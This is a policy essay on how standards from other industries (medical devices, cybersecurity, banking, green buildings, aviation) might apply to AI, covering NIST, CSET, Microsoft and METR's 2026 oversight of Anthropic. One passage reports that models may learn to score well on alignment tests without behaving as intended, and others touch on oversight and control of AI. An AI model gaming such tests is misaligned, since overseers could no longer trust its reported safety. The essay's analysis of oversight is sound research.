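Nearly all software contains components that someone else wrote, so a flaw in one supplier's code can reach every product that includes it. Executive Order 14028 of 2021, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, directed NIST and the Department of Commerce to issue guidance on securing the software supply chain.

 

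Narayanan and colleagues list several obstacles to carrying out that order. Suppliers differ so much that common security measures are hard to write, and there is no agreement on what makes a supplier trustworthy. Some governments also require data to stay within their borders, which can prevent assessors from getting information about a product's security.

Developers copy open AI models from platforms such as Hugging Face, adapt them, and may later pull updates from the originals. An attacker who inserts malicious code into one of a model's open-source components can reach all its copies, and a well-meaning contributor can do similar damage with a careless change. Closed models carry the same risk. In 2023 GPT-4 supported Ask Instacart, EinsteinGPT and Snapchat's My AI, so a weakness in it could affect shoppers, sales staff and teenagers at once. The supplier of a closed model can fix it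 centrally, but outdated copies of an open model may stay in use for years.

### A voluntary framework, and the problem of speed

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014 to fulfil an executive order on critical infrastructure. Companies, academics and officials worked on it together, and organisations could adapt it to their own risks. The April 2018 version was for organisations of all kinds and covered supply chains in more detail. NIST also drew on the framework's language in later resources on cybersecurity education and staffing.

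Narayanan and colleagues call the framework effective, but their evidence is mostly about its influence. They acknowledge that it is hard to measure how well a particular defence works because attackers change tactics so often, and they suggest comparing how often different organisations suffer incidents. That comparison could mislead, because frequent targets have more reason to adopt the framework, and organisations with better monitoring detect more attacks.

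The 2018 revision took four years, which the report considers too slow for AI. Recommendation 9 is for NIST to add an online portal to its AI resource centre, as an unofficial addendum to the AI Risk Management Framework. Companies would post developments as they happened, such as a jump in capability or a fall in the computing needed to achieve one. NIST would check submissions for quality and could use the portal to try out wording for the next revision.

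A portal would help NIST notice that a standard was out of date. It would do less to shorten the time people need to agree on a replacement, and companies would be tempted to use it for advertising.

NIST has since tried to speed up drafting through a pilot called Zero Drafts, described in its *The International AI Standards Landscape*. NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and releases a draft, then submits the text to a standards body once it is well developed. The pilot covers two of the four topics NIST first offered, and in March 2026 staff were still turning outlines into full text. Zero Drafts could save time at the start, but the standards body still has to reach a consensus.

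The backlog of work on AI standards is large. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) quotes Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, as saying at a 2026 conference that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older predictive systems. Companies were by then adopting AI agents. Progress has also been slow in Europe, where the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for the technical standards that support the EU AI Act. Without those standards, companies have to work out for themselves how to meet the Act's general requirements.

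### What LEED points measure

The nonprofit U.S. Green Building Council runs LEED outside the regulatory process and can therefore update it quickly. Developers adopted LEED partly to show that their buildings were sustainable and partly because efficient buildings cost less to run.

"Repurposing the Wheel" cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that LEED buildings caused 50% less greenhouse gas from water use than conventional ones, 48% less from solid waste and 5% less from transport. Each figure covers only one source of emissions, so the overall reduction can be much smaller. Suppose a conventional building causes 100 tonnes of emissions a year, of which 2 come from water, 4 from waste and 30 from transport. The three reductions together would cut emissions by about 4.4 tonnes. The report gives no figure for the energy used to heat, cool and light the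 building.

The report also cites later work by Fiona Greer and colleagues (2019) as evidence that LEED may be less closely tied to environmental outcomes than people had thought. The workshop's presenter added that LEED leaves out how a building operates over its full life, does not measure the energy used in construction well and is poorly suited to developing economies. It is also hard to tell what LEED itself achieved, since public pressure and the prospect of lower bills would have led some developers to build efficiently anyway.

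A points system also encourages developers to pursue the cheapest points, just as a permitted range encourages firms to choose its most profitable end. If an AI standard gave equal credit for publishing a policy and for fixing a dangerous fault, many companies would publish a policy instead of fixing the fault.

### Who checks the certifiers

Firms usually choose and pay their own certifiers, so without accreditation a strict certifier may lose business to a lenient one. Under recommendation 6, OMB would commission an independent body that does no certification, such as a federally funded research centre, to study how to accredit AI certifiers. The report's default is to use existing accreditors, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States.

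The report's alternative is professional associations for engineering and computing. One of these, IEEE, owns one of the AI certification services the report cites, so if IEEE also accredited certifiers, it would be supervising its own competitors. The report doesn't discuss this problem.

Part of this system now exists. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and accreditation bodies have begun accrediting certifiers to audit against it. A certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures for managing AI, not that any particular model is safe.

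Procedures are still worth auditing. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) points out that tampering with training data can leave no visible trace in the finished model, so an auditor has to examine how the developer built it. Certifying the systems themselves is further off. NIST lists conformity assessment among the topics that need more scientific work or maturity before they are standardised, although it is contributing to an international standard on the subject.

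### Summits and testbeds

Recommendation 10 is that standards bodies meet twice a year to discuss how their standards fit together and whether they work. For example, using wood can reduce a building's emissions, but only if it comes from sustainably managed forests and doesn't travel too far, so the Green Building Council works with the Forest Stewardship Council. A general-purpose AI model used in both hospitals and banks could face conflicting reviews from two regulators, and regular meetings might help the regulators agree on one process.

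Changing a standard takes a formal process as well as meetings. ISO opens its standards for comment every five years, and its 165 member countries then vote on changes. Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board to revise AI audit standards. They note that ChatGPT went through several underlying models and gained image features in less than a year, and argue that an audit standard written for its first version would have been inadequate by the end of 2023. They call the spread of fixed, inconsistent standards harmful. A board could act faster than a summit, but it would need authority that the existing standards bodies may not want to give up.

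NIST already does some of the coordination by publishing "crosswalks" that match parts of its AI Risk Management Framework to other frameworks and standards. These help a company see where requirements overlap, but not whether meeting them makes its AI safer.

Recommendation 11 is meant to address the effectiveness of voluntary standards. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised NIST to create testbeds for trustworthy AI, and Narayanan and colleagues want these to work like regulatory sandboxes for voluntary standards. Experts would help developers find out whether their systems met a standard, and NIST would learn how easy the standard was to follow and whether changes in the technology had made it outdated.

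This would not have revealed the problem with LEED, where buildings could earn points without a matching benefit to the climate. To find that kind of weakness, NIST would need to compare harm from systems that meet a standard with harm from similar systems that don't.

The FSB did this more thoroughly with TLAC. When it published the final standard, it also published estimates that the standard would cost 0.02% to 0.028% of GDP a year and bring benefits of at least 0.15% to 0.2%, by making crises rarer and cheaper. Four years later it reviewed whether regulators and banks had put the standard into practice, and left the question of whether the reforms worked to a separate evaluation. If an AI standard came with a similar estimate of the harm it should prevent, NIST could test the standard against that estimate.

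## How far lessons from other industries carry over to AI

Borrowing from an older field takes five steps. Researchers choose a field, describe a mechanism it uses, work out why that mechanism succeeded or failed, check whether the same conditions hold for AI, and then adapt the mechanism or reject it. Checking the conditions matters most, because a rule that works in one industry may depend on circumstances that AI lacks. "Repurposing the Wheel" never sets out these steps and follows them unevenly. It completes all five for substantial equivalence but largely skips checking the conditions for the public lists of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

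| Step | Substantial equivalence | Public blacklists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a field | Medical devices | Money-laundering controls |
| 2. Describe the mechanism | The FDA clears a new device because it closely resembles one already on sale | The FATF names countries with weak controls |
| 3. Find why it worked or failed | Device risks usually come from known features, so old safety data still apply, until many small changes add up | Publicity puts pressure on governments, and most listed countries reformed |
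| 4. Check the conditions for AI | Models keep changing, the effects of changes are hard to predict, and behaviour depends on the setting | Hardly attempted |
| 5. Adapt or reject | Holds only roughly, and only before deployment | Adopt, and extend from countries to companies |

Narayanan and colleagues state the condition that makes the mechanism work for devices, so a reader can see why it fails for AI. They give no checkable condition for the lists. They mention that ChatGPT had raised fears around the world and assume that bigger developments are coming. That is a reason to want such a body, but it doesn't show that the body would work.

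Later authors have also cited the report for more general points about standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), for example, quotes it on the role of standards in governance and interoperability.

### Two larger collections of cases

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offered to pay people to write case studies of standards in other fields. He would normally fund up to 50 hours per case at $75 an hour or more, and writers didn't need to be experts in the field. Standards often take many years to develop, and he hoped people working on AI safety could move faster by learning from earlier attempts.

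Karnofsky said in advance that he preferred cases involving high-stakes activities, such as handling dangerous pathogens or running nuclear plants, and audits that require creativity and sometimes an adversarial attitude to the company. He had studied farm animal welfare himself but thought AI would be harder to check, because an inspector can usually see whether a farm complies. He also wanted cases with rules more complex than a checklist. For example, a rule might require stricter precautions when there is stronger evidence of a dangerous ability. He asked for failures as well as successes, such as the credit ratings that led supposedly cautious institutions to take on too much risk.

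CSET's five cases meet these criteria to different degrees. Medical devices fit well because the stakes are high, and the workshop discussed failures such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious harm after inadequate testing. Cybersecurity has adversaries, and banking has risks that are hard to measure. Green buildings fit badly because a developer who collects easy LEED points rarely endangers anyone, and an inspector can directly check features such as bicycle racks.

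The call produced several dozen case studies. In 2024 Karnofsky published links to those he had permission to share. The collection has many more cases than CSET's report, but it lacks the general reflections he had hoped to write.

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* does compare its cases. In December 2024, the company's Office of Responsible AI gathered independent experts on eight fields: civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Microsoft's August 2025 white paper of the same title drew on their case studies to make recommendations to policymakers.

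Aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals all rely on strict testing before release, which gives strong assurance of safety but can be expensive and slow to adapt. Cybersecurity and bank stress testing deal with systems in changing environments, so regulators there use more adaptive methods. A stress test, which estimates how a bank would cope with a hypothetical crisis, may be used mainly to identify risks, without leading directly to a penalty.

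AI has features of both groups. A model can harm many people before anyone notices a fault, as a drug can, and its risks depend on what people connect it to, as a computer network's do. A regulator could require tests before release and keep monitoring afterwards, but the two compete for money and staff, and the experts saw a possible trade-off of this kind in pharmaceuticals.

Genome editing and nanoscience may resemble general-purpose AI more closely than any of CSET's cases do. Their risks vary so much between applications that experts find it hard to set thresholds without knowing the particular use. This supports classifying AI by use, as the FDA does with medical devices. Classifying by use helps less with a danger present in every use, such as a model's ability to break into computers.

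Microsoft also reports that the experts agreed early design choices are hard to undo. If so, a badly chosen precedent could burden AI regulation for decades, so the fourth step is worth the time.

### What aviation adds

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the aviation paper in Microsoft's series, Alp lists four reasons for testing an aircraft. Manufacturers test to develop the design, to verify that it works and is robust, and to show an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration that it meets the rules. They also test the finished aircraft to verify that it matches the design, complies with regulations and is safe to operate.

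"Repurposing the Wheel" has little on testing whether each product matches the approved design. Such tests could still matter for AI, even though every copy of a model is identical, because people use the model combined with instructions, safety filters and connected tools, and sometimes in a compressed version that is cheaper to run. A developer could test one combination and release another. An AI standard based on aviation would require approval of a specific configuration and a check that the deployed one matched it. Software could do much of this checking automatically, and would detect even a small unapproved update as a mismatch.

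Aviation regulators also base their approval of a design on test evidence that it complies with their requirements, whereas an AI company usually decides for itself whether its test results are good enough.

Aviation's engineering methods are harder to apply to AI. Engineers can calculate the load a wing should bear and then bend the wing until it breaks, but nobody can specify as precisely how a language model should behave in every conversation. Aviation's rules also fit machine learning badly, and certifying AI for use in flight may require a new approach. A regulator that copied those rules would therefore be adopting methods that can't yet certify AI in aviation.

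### Objections to arguing from precedent

One early response to Karnofsky's call was that people in many older fields already agreed on what counted as safe. AI researchers disagree about what evidence would show that a very capable system is safe, so if they adopt another industry's inspection regime, even good inspectors may not know what to check for.

This was still a serious problem in 2026. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field lacks the basic prerequisites for discussing safety standards. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. She says there is no shared understanding of how great the risk of losing control of AI is, what companies are doing about it or how well that works. Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but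 training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra concludes that companies and outside investigators should produce and publish much more evidence, because most current safety claims are too vague to verify.

A member of the committee writing standards for the EU AI Act gave a practical reply to the original objection. If the committee's experts can't agree on any evidence-based way to verify that a type of system is safe enough, the standard gives that system no way to comply. Where the law requires compliance, the developer bears the consequences of the uncertainty because it can't put the system on the market. The committee can therefore finish its work without solving the scientific problem.

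This could work for a mandatory standard, but a voluntary standard that nobody can meet doesn't keep anything off the market. The committee member also acknowledged that the AI Act gives companies some other ways to sell a system legally, and said that experts agree most easily about technology that is clearly too unpredictable. Agreement is harder when millions of people already use a model and nobody can show that it is safe or unsafe. A committee that includes developers probably wouldn't declare that such a model had no way to comply.

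Older fields didn't always know what to test for either. According to Microsoft, strict testing regimes often followed well-documented failures, so regulators learned partly from accidents. AI developers can learn this way from a wrong diagnosis or a security breach, but it is a terrible way to learn about a failure that could kill a large part of the population.

People can also choose a precedent because it suits a conclusion they already hold. CSET drew on finance for indicators of systemic importance and public blacklists, while Microsoft drew on it for stress tests. A comparison with aviation can support opposite policies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was much less developed than that for airplanes and automobiles, and called for more funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation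 and the Standards Metaphor*, interpret this as an argument for delaying regulation. Someone else could use the same comparison to argue that companies should delay releases until the tests improve.

Karnofsky's approach partly guards against selecting only convenient cases, because it publishes criteria in advance and includes failures. Microsoft sells AI, so a finding that strict testing is slow suits its interests. But independent experts wrote its case studies, and the company acknowledges in its summary that strict testing also gives strong assurance. The best protection is probably to publish the conditions each lesson depends on, so that critics can check them.

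Abdu and Jacobs also object to treating companies' evaluations as standards. In their account, a standard gets its authority from consensus among experts, often through a recognised standards body. In other industries, people agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check products against it. In AI, companies and researchers often release evaluations without an agreed standard, and there is little consensus on which evaluation suits which purpose. A company can choose tests its model does well on and present the results as though they had the authority of an ISO standard.

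Writing evaluations can also make a company look like an expert in subjects far from computing. An AI developer that writes a test for child safety or election misinformation may seem qualified to set policy on either. Abdu and Jacobs compare this with the headlines about GPT-4 passing the bar exam, which is not the same as practising law. They want standards to be agreed before evaluations, and the public interest to be considered in the process. They also warn that making evaluations more like standards would not be enough, since both involve political choices about whose safety matters and which harms to measure.

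*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) defends private standards. It argues that practical constraints make ideal governance unachievable, and that voluntary consensus standards, developed openly with many kinds of participants, are the most promising "second-best" approach. Its evidence includes the success of standards in governing earlier digital technologies.

Much of this is compatible with Abdu and Jacobs, who mainly criticise tests that bypass the open process Mueller and Yoo rely on. The main disagreement is about how much voluntary standards can achieve. Many digital standards need little enforcement, because a device that doesn't follow a networking protocol can't connect to networks that use it. But a company that ignores a safety standard may save money and release its product sooner. Private standard-setting doesn't always stay open, either. Abdu and Jacobs point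 out that from around the 1980s small groups of firms began to produce standards faster by leaving out other interests, and that powerful companies may favour complex standards because they burden competitors. Mueller and Yoo's approach therefore needs buyers, insurers or governments that will insist on the standard, and rules that keep the process open.

### Proposals from 2026

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside banks, as a precedent. Karnofsky's call had also mentioned bank supervision as a possible model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access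 to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices.

The feature borrowed from banking is a permanent presence inside the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR lacks almost everything else that makes a bank supervisor effective. Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't opt out of their oversight, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, and it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

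METR's later publications partly answer this objection. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) still worked under older terms, with only Anthropic's internal risk report to go on. The company could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. For its November reviews, METR also saw extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic on an important question.

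An outside assessor of an AI company can't always show why it reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

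These redactions matter more for METR than for a bank supervisor, which can keep its findings confidential and still order the bank to change. METR can't order a company to change, so its influence depends largely on persuading outsiders, who need evidence to judge whether it is right. Legal powers would solve this problem and answer much of Gyges's objection, but not Cotra's. Bank supervisors can check a bank against detailed capital rules, while evaluators inside an AI company have few agreed technical standards and must rely heavily on the company's own commitments.

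Another proposal is for a US AI watchdog modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. This would let the industry pay for its own oversight and use its own experts, many of whom would be hard for a government to hire. Gyges argues that societies generally let industries regulate themselves only where free speech is at stake, as with film ratings. FINRA is a counterexample, but the government backs it. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA itself. An AI watchdog would need the same backing, because if membership were voluntary, companies could leave as soon as it became strict.

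Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, has proposed an AI commission modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors and inspects them throughout their working lives. Reactors are large, few in number and fixed in place, and engineers understand the main ways they fail. But once a developer releases an open AI model, anyone can copy it, and no inspector can find every copy. The comparison works better for training the largest models, which takes big data centres that a regulator could locate and license. Even there, the commission would need agreed tests to decide who gets a licence.

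Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has called for FDA-style approval of AI, which would require a company to show that its product is acceptable before selling it. But this kind of approval depends on the product having a defined intended use, as a pacemaker does, and a general-purpose model has none. Approval would be more practical for a particular application, such as medical advice, or for a few specified dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

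The White House has rejected an "FDA for AI". Its Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic has signed, relies instead on companies' pledges to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.
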